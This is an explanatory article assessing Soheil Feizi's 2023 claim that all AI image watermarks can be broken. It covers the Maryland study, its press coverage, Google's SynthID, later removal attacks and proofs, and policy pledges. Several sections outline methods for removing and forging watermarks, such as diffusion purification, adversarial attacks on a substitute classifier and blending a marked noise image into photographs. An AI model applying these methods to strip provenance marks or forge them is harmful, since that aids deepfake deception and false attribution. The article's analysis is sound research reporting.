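# Soheil Feizi's 2023 claim that all AI image watermarks can be broken

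## What Soheil Feizi said and how it was reported

In October 2023 Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told the magazine Wired about a study of watermarks meant to identify AI-generated images. "We broke all of them," he said. Most of these watermarks are signals that a program hides in a picture, where people do not notice them but a matching program can read them.

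Feizi's team did defeat the published watermarks it tested, including a couple used by the popular image generator Stable Diffusion. Some were far easier to defeat than others, and the most resistant could be defeated only by changes that can leave traces in the picture. The team did not test SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google DeepMind had released about five weeks before the interview. So "all of them" is true of the watermarks the team tested, but much of the press coverage didn't say which ones those were.

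### How an invisible watermark works

A watermarking system uses one program to put a signal in an image and another, the detector, to look for it. The two share a key, which is a secret pattern or string of bits. The first program encodes the key in the image, either while an AI model is generating it or afterwards. The detector takes any image, tries to read the key from it and scores the match. If the score passes a threshold, the detector classifies the image as marked.

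*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a 32-bit key. The detector identifies an image as watermarked if at least 24 of the bits it reads match the key. It also reads 32 bits from an image that never carried the watermark, and on average half of them will match by chance. If the bits behave like coin tosses, about one unmarked image in 286 will reach 24 matches without any tampering, producing a false positive.

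The designer can make false positives rarer by raising the threshold. At 28 bits out of 32, they fall to roughly one in 100,000. But this makes the watermark more fragile, because an edit needs to flip only five bits of a marked image for the detector to miss it, down from nine.

Removal and forgery, by contrast, are deliberate. To remove a watermark, someone alters a marked image until its score drops below the threshold, ideally without spoiling the picture. Feizi and his co-authors call the resulting misses evasion errors. To forge a watermark, someone takes an image the AI system did not make, such as an ordinary photograph, and alters it until the detector finds the watermark there. Feizi and his co-authors call this spoofing, and they worry that a forger could hurt a company's reputation by making a real, obscene picture look like the product of its model. DailyAI's *AI image watermarks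 don’t work, and probably never will* (2023) added another motive, discrediting genuine photographic evidence by making it look AI-generated.

The study's "spoofing error" counts every unmarked image that the detector flags, whether by accident or because someone deliberately fooled it, and the coverage tended not to distinguish the two. DailyAI wrote that the better a method was at catching AI fakes, the more likely it was to flag real images, as if this were a serious defect in everyday use. The trade-off that Feizi's team proved applies to images that have already been attacked. Zhao and colleagues note that on images nobody has tampered with, designers aim to keep both missed watermarks and false flags near zero, and a well-made detector comes close.

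### From the preprint to the headlines

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies committed at a White House meeting to develop ways of telling users when content is AI-generated, such as watermarking, according to Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?* (2023). DeepMind released a beta version of SynthID in late August. On 29 September, Feizi and six University of Maryland colleagues posted their preprint, *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023). Wired published Kate Knibbs's article about it on 3 October, and TRAILS, a research institute involving the university, later republished the text on its own site as *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*.

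Knibbs warned readers that the paper, by Saberi and colleagues, had not yet passed peer review. It has since passed, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, published it in 2024.

In the Wired article, Feizi says "We don't have any reliable watermarking at this point" just before his famous sentence. He was blunter about what the study calls low-perturbation watermarks, which change an image only slightly in numerical terms, saying "There's no hope." At the end of the paper, however, Saberi and colleagues call designing a robust watermark "a challenging, but not necessarily impossible task". They say the watermark would have to change the image substantially, a simple classifier should not be able to learn to spot it, and noise copied from other marked images should not fool the detector.

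Knibbs quoted that conclusion and remarked that the paper was "slightly sunnier" than its author, but only in the last lines of the article, after readers had formed an impression from the headline and opening. She also gave considerable space to researchers who still saw a use for watermarks, so the article as a whole is fairer than the three or four words most people took from it.

The two positions are compatible, since "all of them" can mean the watermarks in the study, and "no hope" was about one group only. Feizi also told The Verge that month that the problem of AI disinformation, for which watermarking was the proposed solution, "is theoretically impossible to be solved reliably". UMD's Department of Computer Science reproduced the remark in an excerpt, *Watermarks Aren’t the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation*. That claim is harder to reconcile with his own paper, because the paper's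 theorem is narrower. It guarantees errors when marked and unmarked images lie close together, but the paper states explicitly that the guarantee becomes vacuous when they lie far apart.

He also told Tech Brew that an unreliable watermark provides "zero information", which is too strong. That might be fair if someone had attacked every image, but most people who post a picture will not have attacked it, so the detector's result is still informative for their pictures.

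### Three different claims

The statement that researchers "broke all of them" could be taken to mean that the team broke every watermark it tested, that it broke every watermark in existence, or that no watermark can ever work. The experiments directly address the first claim. Establishing the second would require access to systems that companies had not opened to outsiders, and the third would require a proof that also covers future watermarks.

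The researchers themselves first qualified the claim when a reporter asked. According to Inquirer Technology's *Study says watermarking AI images doesn’t work* (2023), they told the technology site The Register that they had not analysed Google's or OpenAI's mechanisms, but that their attacks could break "every existing watermark that we have encountered". A later article on election deepfakes, TRAILS's *Don’t Count on Watermarking to Prevent Artificial Intelligence Deepfake Election Chaos*, makes an even more cautious claim, that the team stripped "the vast majority of watermarks" from AI-generated images.

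Other outlets wrote about watermarks in general. In TechRadar's *We broke them all*, Afifi-Sabet reported that the Maryland researchers had found a way to break "all of the existing methods". The headline rearranged Feizi's words but kept them in quotation marks. The Verge wrote that the team had broken all the methods available through current technology. Ars Technica republished Knibbs's article under a headline about how easy AI watermarks are to defeat, without specifying which ones.

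The UMD Department of Computer Science excerpted another story under the title *Researchers Say Current AI Watermarks Are Trivial to Remove*, which has the same problem. "Trivial" is a poor word for the harder cases, where the team had to train its own classifier on thousands of images before it could attack. Oddly, the same story credits a Maryland team with a watermark that is nearly impossible to remove without ruining the content.

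DailyAI made the second claim near the top of its article, writing that Feizi's team "tested every existing watermarking technique and broke them all". Further down, it correctly wrote that the team "only tested the available watermarks", which did not include Google's and Meta's.

DailyAI also stated the third claim most clearly, with the headline that watermarks "don't work, and probably never will". The Inquirer's page title was about a study finding AI watermarking "useless", a verdict that is not in the paper's conclusion. GZERO Media's *Can watermarks stop AI deception* repeated Feizi's phrase "theoretically impossible" as evidence that watermarking might be futile. A different team published a more general impossibility result that November, which Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) describe in *Watermarking in the Sand*, but it depends on its own assumptions.

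Some of this came from Feizi himself. In his email to The Register summarising the study, he wrote that the approaches of "Google and other tech giants" were "not going to work". He had a reason to think so, because his theorem applies to SynthID if SynthID alters images only slightly. But this was a prediction about a system his team had not examined, and it reached readers as though it were a finding.

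### Why "visible" was the wrong word

Wired's article also contains a substantive mistake. Knibbs described low-perturbation watermarks as invisible to the naked eye and high-perturbation ones as "visible". Tech Brew wrote of "actually visible watermarks", and DailyAI said the high-perturbation method adds a visible element to the image. A reader of these descriptions would naturally picture a logo in the corner.

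The study tested two high-perturbation watermarks, Tree-Ring and StegaStamp, which their developers both presented as invisible. In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) trained a neural network to hide a string of bits in a photograph so that a camera could still recover it from a print. They claimed that the result "approaches perceptual invisibility". That is slightly generous, since Zhao and colleagues compared examples of four watermarks and found that StegaStamp distorted the image most, but the watermark is still far less visible than a logo.

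Tree-Ring is the more instructive case. It works with diffusion models, image generators that turn a field of random noise into a picture step by step. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) hide their key in the starting noise, as a pattern of rings among its frequencies. Their detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise and checks it for the key. Because different noise produces a different picture, the watermark somewhat changes the layout of the scene, but nothing is stamped on the finished picture. Wen and colleagues call the result "invisible to humans".

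Saberi and colleagues sorted the watermarks by the average numerical distance between a marked image and its unmarked counterpart. Tree-Ring counts as high-perturbation because it scored 117.58, while nothing in the low-perturbation group scored above 7.26. Anyone comparing the two Tree-Ring images side by side could see that they differ, but not which one carries the watermark, and in ordinary use there is only one image.

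The confusion probably began in the research papers. Saberi and colleagues note that earlier work called low-perturbation watermarks "imperceptible or invisible", and they write of "notable changes" in the other group, so readers may infer that those watermarks are visible. Zhao and colleagues had gone further and called watermarks like Tree-Ring "somewhat 'visible'", with the word in quotation marks, meaning that the marked picture no longer looks the same as the original. Knibbs quotes their paper in the same paragraph where she uses "visible" without the quotation marks, which changes its meaning.

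Treating "low-perturbation" as a synonym for "invisible" makes Feizi's "There's no hope" seem to cover every invisible watermark, including SynthID. But an invisible watermark can still change the image a great deal, as Tree-Ring does. Tech Brew put SynthID in the low-perturbation group, while the Verge excerpt put it among the "high perturbation" methods. The study's table of distances doesn't include it.

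## How the 2023 study removed and forged watermarks

Saberi and colleagues tested seven watermarks. DwtDct and DwtDctSvd use classical signal processing to convert an image into a set of frequencies and slightly change some of the resulting numbers to encode a key. RivaGAN, WatermarkDM, MBRS and StegaStamp use neural networks that learn to hide a key and read it back. Tree-Ring puts its key in the noise from which an image is generated. According to Zhao and colleagues, Stable Diffusion used DwtDctSvd as its default watermark and also used RivaGAN.

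The main test used 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and a watermarked copy of each. Tree-Ring can't watermark an existing photograph, so for that method the team used an image generator to make pictures from simple captions naming an ImageNet category. The team then attacked the images and measured how well each detector still distinguished watermarked images from unwatermarked ones.

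The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, a researcher gradually lowers the detector's threshold and plots the share of watermarked images it catches against the share of unmarked images it wrongly flags. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked image scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give unmarked images the higher scores.

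AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no company would use. A service that checks millions of pictures needs very few false positives, and a detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss many marked images at that setting. A later benchmark, *WAVES*, therefore measures the share of marked images a detector catches at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A set of 100 unmarked images is too small to measure a rate that low.

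### Diffusion purification

The first attack adds random noise to a marked image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The noise obscures the faint watermark and some fine detail. The model restores detail that looks natural, but nothing causes it to restore the watermark. Other researchers had proposed the technique in 2022 as a defense to protect image classifiers from maliciously altered pictures.

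The attacker needs only the image and a diffusion model, not the key, the detector or the name of the watermark. The attack lowers the detection scores of marked images but doesn't consistently raise those of unmarked ones.

The parameter t, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the amount of noise. At t = 0.2, AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.64 for RivaGAN, DwtDct, DwtDctSvd, WatermarkDM and MBRS. With 100 images on each side, sampling error is about 0.04 near the chance level of 0.5, so the worst of these detectors was indistinguishable from chance and the best was only slightly better. An earlier version of the paper gave a more practical measure. Even with 5% false positives, the detectors it tested caught fewer than a fifth of the purified images.

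Detection of StegaStamp and Tree-Ring hardly declined, with AUROCs of 0.966 and 0.976. Adding more noise began to defeat StegaStamp but increasingly degraded the image.

Saberi and colleagues write in their abstract that purification removes the weaker watermarks "by applying minimal changes to images", but their own quality measurements make that hard to accept. For DwtDct at t = 0.2, they report a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of about 26 dB and a structural similarity index (SSIM) of 0.72. PSNR is a logarithmic score based on the average squared difference between two images' pixels, and closer matches score higher. At 26 dB, a typical pixel value is off by about 5% of the full range. SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark, and identical images score 1.

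Zhao and colleagues tested the StegaStamp watermark on other photographs. The marked images scored 28.5 dB and 0.91, and the researchers thought the watermark blurred them noticeably. By both measures, purification changed the DwtDct images more than adding a StegaStamp watermark changed these photographs.

These scores don't show whether a viewer would notice the changes. A diffusion model replaces lost detail with plausible inventions, which lowers both scores even when the result looks like a clean photograph. The word "minimal" may be fair if the attacker only wants a convincing picture to post, but it's wrong if small lettering or a distant face has to stay unchanged.

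Zhao and colleagues developed much the same attack at about the same time. Their version usually adds the noise to an embedding, a compact representation of the image made by a neural network. They tested it on 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated pictures, with detectors set to a false positive rate of about 1%. It removed DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and a third watermark, SSL, from more than 99% of images. For RivaGAN they report 98% removal with PSNR still above 30 dB, so a gentler attack than the one in the Maryland study can work. Only heavy noise removed StegaStamp. Tree-Ring's detector still caught at least 99.4% of marked images after every regeneration attack they tried. The two teams used different images and measures but found the same split between weak and resistant watermarks.

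### What the theorem guarantees

The failure of five detectors doesn't show that a better one would fail too, so Saberi and colleagues also give a theorem about all possible detectors. It depends on the Wasserstein distance between the marked and unmarked images. This is the average difference between paired images when each marked image is matched with an unmarked one in the way that makes that average smallest. The difference between two images is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences.

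The proof starts from the noise. Adding random noise to an image could produce any of a whole cloud of noisy images. If a marked and an unmarked image start close together, their clouds overlap, and no detector can be sure which of the two a picture in the overlap came from. Averaging over the cheapest pairing of marked with unmarked images limits how well any detector can do on the whole collection. Cleaning the image afterwards can't help the detector, because the cleaning model sees only the noisy picture and can't recover what the noise destroyed. The result, Theorem 1 in the paper, is:

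evasion error + spoofing error ≥ 1 − erf( (W / 2√2) × √(a / (1 − a)) )

W is the Wasserstein distance, and a is the retained-signal term, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the attacker adds noise. The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. If W is tiny, the two error rates must add up to nearly 1, as they do with random guessing. The theorem guarantees almost nothing when W is large, because the right-hand side is then close to 0.

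The following calculation uses the paper's published values, but the paper does not report these results. With the paper's noise schedule, a is about 0.68 at t = 0.2, so the formula multiplies the distance W by roughly 0.52 before applying erf. For RivaGAN, one of the watermarks that failed, the average distance in the paper is a little over 4, which gives an input of about 2.2. The guaranteed sum of the two error rates is then only about 0.002. For DwtDct, which also failed, it is about 0.00004. To guarantee a sum of 0.5, the distance would have to be about 0.9.

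The measured errors were much larger. An AUROC of 0.6 normally means the two error rates add up to about 0.8 or more, even at the best threshold.

There is a reason the true guarantee may be higher. Saberi and colleagues paired each image with its own marked copy and averaged the distances, because computing the exact Wasserstein distance is expensive. Some other pairing might be cheaper, so their figures are upper bounds on W. (There is also a reason it may be lower. The distances fit pixel values that run from 0 to 1, while diffusion models usually work on a scale from −1 to 1, which would double W.)

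The authors interpret their theorem more favourably. They plot the guaranteed error against W and call it "considerable, for real-world values of Wasserstein distance". Their description could be right if the true distances are several times smaller than the averages, but they didn't measure those distances. It is also closer to right when more noise is added. By the same calculation, the guarantee for RivaGAN rises to about 0.05 at t = 0.3, though by then damage to the picture is becoming a problem.

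The result rests mainly on the measurements, since the theorem adds little at the noise level of the main test. Purification defeated the five detectors in their existing form, but at these distances the theorem doesn't rule out a better detector that could still find the same watermarks afterward.

Zhao and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee. They compare the noise with the size of the watermark after the embedding, which tends to shrink a watermark much more than the picture. In their plotted example for DwtDctSvd, the noise is 1.16 times the size of the watermark, so their formula implies that any detector allowed 1% false positives must miss roughly nine in ten marked images. They say the guarantee also covers watermarks not yet invented, provided the change to the image stays within a set limit.

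The weak point is the extent to which the embedding shrinks the watermark. Researchers can measure this for a given image and its marked copy, but for a neural network they have no useful limit that holds for every watermark. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could create a watermark that the embedding enlarges, which would better resist this form of the attack.

The Maryland paper's second theorem is about deepfake detectors that look for signs of fakery rather than a watermark. It shows that when real and fake images are similar, such a detector can't be both very accurate and very tolerant of noise, and that this trade-off gets worse as fakes improve. Experiments on manipulated faces showed the same pattern. This theorem is the part of the paper closest to Feizi's "theoretically impossible" remark, but it isn't about watermark detectors.

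### Training a substitute for the detector

Zhao and colleagues suggested developing watermarks like Tree-Ring because it had survived their attack. Saberi and colleagues disagreed and designed their second attack for Tree-Ring and StegaStamp.

The team trained its own image classifier to tell watermarked images from unmarked ones, using 7,500 of each. Without the watermark key, the classifier was right more than 99.8% of the time on images held back from training. The team then searched for small pixel changes that made this classifier give the wrong answer, and applied the same changes to images given to the real detector. The real detector misclassified them too, although the team had made no use of its inner workings.

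Tree-Ring's AUROC fell to 0.14 when the team changed each colour value by no more than 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so the detector usually rated unmarked images as more likely to be watermarked than marked ones. In at least one version of this test, the team attacked both marked and unmarked images, pushing the two groups' scores past each other, which would help explain a result so far below chance. Flipping the detector's answers wouldn't fix it, since it would then be wrong about every image that nobody had attacked. The attack also worked on pictures made from a different set of captions, so the classifier hadn't just memorised the ImageNet categories.

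StegaStamp was much harder to remove. Its detector fell to chance level only when the attack could change colour values by up to 14 steps, and Saberi and colleagues warn that changes this large may leave visible artifacts. The claim that the study broke the watermarks therefore needs more qualification for StegaStamp than for the other six.

The Maryland paper and the one by Zhao and colleagues evidently measure distance on the same scale, so these attacks can be compared with the watermarks themselves. Zhao and colleagues define PSNR for pixel values between 0 and 1, and their RivaGAN measurement converts to a distance of about 4.2 for a colour image 256 pixels square, which matches the Maryland figure for RivaGAN. On this scale, changing every colour value by 2 steps gives a distance of at most 3.5. Tree-Ring's own distance is more than thirty times as large.

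Changing the image a lot therefore did not by itself protect a watermark. Most of Tree-Ring's distance comes from a different scene layout, which the attacker can leave alone while disturbing only what the detector reads. The sizes are closer with StegaStamp. The attack can move an image by up to 24, while the watermark moves it by about 17, a figure converted from the PSNR that Zhao and colleagues measured. Removing StegaStamp this way may change a picture more than adding it did.

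The two teams also disagree about how much the attacker needs. Zhao and colleagues object that the substitute attack requires many queries to the image generator, while their own attack needs only the marked image. Saberi and colleagues present the requirement as modest, because an attacker could collect marked images from the internet without consulting the detector. They are probably right that a few thousand examples are easy to find for a popular generator that marks all its images. But the examples must share some pattern for the classifier to learn, and the attacker must know which images carry the watermark. This is much more work than purification, which needs no examples.

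Purification also partly countered the second attack. When the team purified Tree-Ring images attacked with changes of up to 4 steps, AUROC recovered to 0.891. Purification removes most of the attacker's small changes but leaves the Tree-Ring watermark intact, though it failed against larger changes.

### Forging a watermark

For the third attack, forgery, the team used each watermarking system to mark an image of random noise, then blended that image into ordinary photographs. The blended photographs kept enough of the watermark for detectors to flag them. Tree-Ring marks only images made by its own generator, so the team used the generator to produce a noisy image and blended that instead.

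The forger needs a way to get the system to produce a marked image of their choosing, but never learns the key. Getting such an image is easier than it sounds if the system is open to the public. Forging is harder when a company marks only its own model's output than when it marks any picture a user uploads, though the Tree-Ring result suggests that access to a generator that produces the requested image may be enough.

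To make the test more realistic, the team also cropped and rotated images, which made every watermark they tried worse at separating genuinely marked images from forgeries. RivaGAN resisted forgery best, but some forgeries still passed as genuine even at thresholds strict enough to keep false positives rare. Those few successes matter more than the average to a company worried about its reputation, because a forger can try many pictures and publish the one that works.

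## Google's SynthID and the tests since 2023

Feizi hadn't tested Google's approach when he wrote in 2023 that it was "not going to work". The Verge article that the UMD Department of Computer Science excerpted includes Google's own warning that SynthID "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations". Since then, Google has put the watermark on billions of images, and several outsiders have tried to remove it.

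### How SynthID marks an image

Google DeepMind described SynthID two years after its launch, in *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). The system works on finished pictures. One neural network, the encoder, makes a very slightly altered copy of an image, and another, the decoder, looks for the alteration. DeepMind trains both networks so that the decoder can tell marked from unmarked images even after random edits such as cropping and compression. A limit on visible change stops the encoder from making the watermark too strong.

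DeepMind wanted a single watermark for all of Google's present and future models, so SynthID's encoder has to change pixels in a finished picture. Tree-Ring puts its key in the starting noise, which ties the watermark to one kind of image generator. Because SynthID's changes could be visible, team members compared marked and unmarked copies side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The team usually wanted the success rate to be within ten percentage points of guessing.

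The decoder produces a detection score and separately reads a payload, a string of bits that can record details such as which company's model made the image. The system can also return an inconclusive result when a score doesn't clearly fit either marked or unmarked images.

Gowal and colleagues published test results for SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners. They applied 30 kinds of everyday edit to 10,000 photographs, with the detector set to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. SynthID-O's detector caught 99.98% of watermarked images after edits of random strength and 99.72% after the most severe ones. StegaStamp's caught about 72% and 67%, mainly because it handled changes to the image's geometry poorly. Yet StegaStamp was the hardest watermark to remove in the Maryland study, so a good score against everyday edits is evidently a poor guide to how well a watermark survives an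 attacker, and vice versa.

SynthID may be closer to the low-perturbation watermarks, the group for which Feizi saw "no hope". Human raters found the most new flaws in images marked with StegaStamp and the fewest in those marked with SynthID-O, which suggests that SynthID changes images less than StegaStamp does. But this is only a guess, because Gowal and colleagues found that numerical measures of image change poorly predicted what the raters saw.

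### The attackers Google had in mind

The DeepMind team considered both of the Maryland study's removal strategies: regenerating an image with another AI model, and training a substitute for the detector. They also considered forgery and the theft of the networks or their secret keys. They write that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make attacks too expensive to carry out at scale for people who can use the system but can't see inside it.

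Google says it made SynthID robust to "weak" regeneration models but makes no such claim about strong ones. It also publishes no success rates for deliberate attacks. The 99.98% figure therefore doesn't address Feizi's claim, which was about attackers rather than cropping.

To prevent forgery, SynthID's encoder fits each watermark to its image, so a watermark copied from one image should not work on another. This responds directly to the Maryland team's method of forging watermarks by blending a marked image into ordinary photographs. DeepMind also explored storing a compact description of every generated image, so that a forger would have to match a stored record as well as fool the decoder.

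Google keeps the networks and keys for its own products secret, which makes attacks harder, though the Maryland team's substitute attack needed neither. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it can't recall images already in circulation, so those images keep any weakness in the encoder that marked them.

### A watermark in mass use

In October 2025 Gowal and colleagues put the total at more than ten billion images and video frames. The next spring Google announced that people had made more than 100 billion images and videos with its AI tools, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026). By October 2026 the company's count of marked items, which includes content from partner companies, had passed 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). These totals don't all cover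 the same things, so they are a poor measure of growth.

OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that OpenAI adds it to its images alongside C2PA metadata, a signed record of an image's origin attached to the file. Someone can strip the metadata from the file, whereas SynthID is in the pixels.

On 7 October 2026 Google opened its detector website to everyone. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that it can read watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. A negative result proves little, because many image generators don't use SynthID. Positive results can also be disputed. Two weeks after the opening, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had flagged five politicians' images, which the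 people who posted them said were not AI-made.

A public detector also helps attackers, who can use it to check whether they have removed a watermark. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google bars bulk queries. This slows down anyone trying to learn the detector's behaviour from thousands of results, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to remove the watermark from a single image.

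### Attempts to remove SynthID

In 2025, the University of Waterloo in Canada made the most sweeping claim since Feizi's. Its announcement, *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, said that "any" AI image watermark can be removed, even by an attacker who knows nothing about its design. The same announcement gives the success rate as "more than 50 per cent of the time" on different AI models, including SynthID's. Detection of SynthID fell from 100% to about 21%, according to an article from the United Nations University. That is a serious failure for a deployed watermark, but roughly one marked image in five still triggered the detector, so the claim that any watermark can be removed is true of types of watermark rather than of every image.

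The UNU article also wrongly calls a detection rate below 50% worthless because it is "no better than random chance". A coin toss would flag half of all images, marked or unmarked. A detector that catches 43% of marked images and almost never flags an unmarked one is much better than that, and it will probably catch someone who posts many fakes.

In April 2026 a developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID and published code that could supposedly remove the watermark or add it to ordinary photographs. Google denied the claim, according to *Google Disputes Claim That Its SynthID AI Watermark Was Reverse-Engineered*. Neither the developer nor Google is a neutral judge of whether the code works, so without an independent test the episode should count for very little either way.

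In August, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in a peer-reviewed paper that they had removed SynthID from all 20 images they tried, without visible damage. The sample is small, but 20 successes out of 20 would be very unlikely if the method usually failed. The conventional 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 83% to 100%. The larger worry is that these 20 images, in a test run by the method's inventors, may not resemble the enormous variety of pictures that carry SynthID.

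Together, the Waterloo and Cao results are strong evidence that a capable attacker can remove SynthID from many images. Neither gives a reliable removal rate for the watermark as Google and OpenAI now use it, and Google may have updated the system since the Waterloo test.

### The traces that removal leaves

All these tests count an attack as successful if the detector misses the watermark and the picture still looks good. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) argue in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* that an attacker also needs "forensic stealth", meaning that the removal leaves no recognisable pattern of its own in the pixels. Someone who removes the watermark from a fake political image wants it to pass as an ordinary picture, but an investigator who finds such a pattern can still tell that something is wrong.

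They examined six published removal methods, including the Waterloo tool and the 2023 regeneration attack by Zhao and colleagues. For three of these, they started with about 158,000 images, ran half through the removal process and left the other half alone. The other three methods were slower or worked only on certain images, so those sets were smaller. They trained a separate image classifier for each method to tell processed images from clean ones. They also applied ordinary edits to some images of both kinds, so that the classifiers wouldn't flag every edited image as one with its watermark removed.

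At a 1% false positive rate, each of the six classifiers caught at least 99% of the processed images. A single classifier trained on all six methods caught 97.6%, but this fell to 82% at a 0.1% false positive rate.

Results this good often mean that a classifier has found a shortcut, and Goonatilake and Ateniese looked for one. Images processed with the Waterloo tool, for instance, had larger files on average than clean images, so file size alone would have separated the two groups fairly well. When the researchers stored every image in a format with a fixed file size, the classifier did just as well.

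They then ran five of the six attacks on 150 watermarked images each, leaving out the sixth because its code wasn't available. Only one of the 750 outputs succeeded on all counts, losing the watermark, staying close enough to the original picture and escaping the classifier.

The published counts also show that 317 outputs passed the two usual tests, including all 150 from the Waterloo tool. The watermark in this experiment was in the image's starting noise, so Cao and colleagues appear to be wrong that the Waterloo tool can't remove that type. The attack by Zhao and colleagues removed the watermark in only one of 150 attempts, yet the classifier recognised all 150 outputs.

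The study mostly supports Feizi's claim that an attacker can make the detector miss the watermark, but it challenges the assumption that doing so is enough for the attack to succeed.

Even that conclusion is limited, because each classifier was trained on thousands of outputs from the method it was meant to detect, and the experiments don't show that it would detect a new one. JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads, reduced detection of the Waterloo tool's outputs to 70%. Goonatilake and Ateniese also altered the outputs of another method specifically to evade its classifier, which then missed nearly all of them. A newly trained classifier separated those altered images from clean ones perfectly, but a defender would have to know about the change and obtain examples to train one. Goonatilake and Ateniese did not test SynthID.

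A false-positive rate of 1% is also far too high for screening a large platform. Suppose that one image in 10,000 has had a watermark removed. Out of a million images, the classifier would catch 99 of the 100 processed ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so roughly 99 flags in 100 would be false. Goonatilake and Ateniese recommend treating a flag as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. The classifier makes more sense for a journalist examining one suspicious picture than for a social network checking every image.

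Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that a watermark can in principle be removed without leaving such traces. They divide an image into the content, which an attacker must preserve, and the fine detail, which can vary without anyone minding. An ideal remover would keep the content and replace the detail with a fresh sample of the detail found in clean images with that content. Its outputs would then have the same distribution as clean images, so no test could distinguish the two better than chance, even with the key. The proof assumes that such a remover exists and can stay within the permitted amount of change. Nobody knows how to build one for a real watermark, but the one-in-750 result covers the removal methods of 2026 and may not hold for later ones.

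### An impossibility proof and a security proof

Ateniese also co-wrote *Watermarks in the Sand*, the 2023 impossibility result that Edelman, Zhang and Barak described for general readers. The result rests on the need to limit false positives. A usable detector must flag almost no unmarked images, so only a tiny share of the good images that could answer a given request can count as marked.

In the proof, an attacker starts with a marked picture and makes many small random edits, keeping an edit only if the picture remains as good as before. After enough edits, the result is close to a random choice from the good pictures, and the detector will almost certainly classify it as unmarked. The attacker needs no key and no access to the detector. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge quality reliably and that the edits can reach a wide enough range of good pictures.

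Those assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Goonatilake and Ateniese included a practical version of this attack among their six methods. It removed the watermark from all 150 images, but only 64 stayed close enough to the original. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a picture of equal quality, not a nearly identical one. The changes are a serious problem for someone who needs a particular face to stay the same, but hardly for someone who wants any convincing picture of a riot.

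Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, seem to prove the opposite. They put their watermark in the starting noise and tested it on Stable Diffusion. The attacker may study many marked and unmarked samples and send the detector a large batch of queries, but must choose all the queries in advance. The attacker receives a new marked image only after that, and tries to remove its watermark within a limit on how far the image's underlying noise may move.

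Under these rules, Lee and Chang prove that no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than someone who simply adds random noise about 1.4 times as large (exactly √2). "Secure" here means only that an attacker can't beat this noise with a small change aimed precisely at the detector's weak point. The theorem doesn't rule out an attack that destroys the watermark if random noise of that size would destroy it too.

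The two results can both be true because they limit the attacker differently. *Watermarks in the Sand* requires the picture to remain good but lets it move any distance from the original, while Lee and Chang limit that distance. Two equally good pictures can be very far apart numerically, as the marked and unmarked versions of a Tree-Ring image are, so an attacker with no distance limit can produce pictures that the security proof doesn't cover.

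Lee and Chang's paper also shows how much a defence's security depends on the access an attacker is assumed to have. An earlier defence, which they had helped design, had a proof that assumed the attacker had no access to the detector. They show that an attacker who can send the detector a batch of queries can recover the long-term secret and break the defence completely. They cite SynthID's publicly available detector as a reason to take such attackers seriously.

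The new proof doesn't apply to SynthID, which marks finished pictures and uses a different design. Google's ban on bulk queries doesn't meet the proof's conditions either. The proof assumes that attackers can't use each answer to decide what to try next or test the image they want to clean, but a person who uploads one picture at a time can do both. The older impossibility argument does apply to SynthID, whether or not the detector is public, provided that the attacker's edits and judgement of quality are good enough.

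## Watermarks on political images and the dispute over their value

The attacks described so far came from researchers with time, computing power and a reason to succeed. Someone who fakes a picture of a politician may not know that it carries a watermark. Much of the disagreement over Feizi's claim is about how common such people are and how much good it does to catch them.

### What companies and governments promised

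The White House pledges of July 2023 were voluntary and not specifically about elections. The companies agreed to develop watermarks or other provenance systems for images and sound from their future models, and tools for checking whether a file came from their own system. The pledges were to last until regulations on the same issues took effect, and there was no penalty for a company that did not meet them. Google has since built both for images, but it did not open its detector to everyone until October 2026.

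President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to study ways of labelling and authenticating AI content, and then to write guidance to help federal agencies mark their own material. The order did not require companies to watermark anything. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

Twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and X, signed the election accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. It covered convincing AI fakes of candidates and election officials, and AI-made material that misled people about how to vote. The companies promised only to work towards marking realistic AI content with machine-readable information, where appropriate. The commitments ran through 2024 and have since lapsed.

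Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is the only one of the four that legally binds the companies. It requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as AI-made. They can use a watermark, signed metadata or some other method. The marking must be robust "as far as this is technically feasible", taking cost and the state of the art into account, so a company doesn't break the law merely because a researcher removes its watermark.

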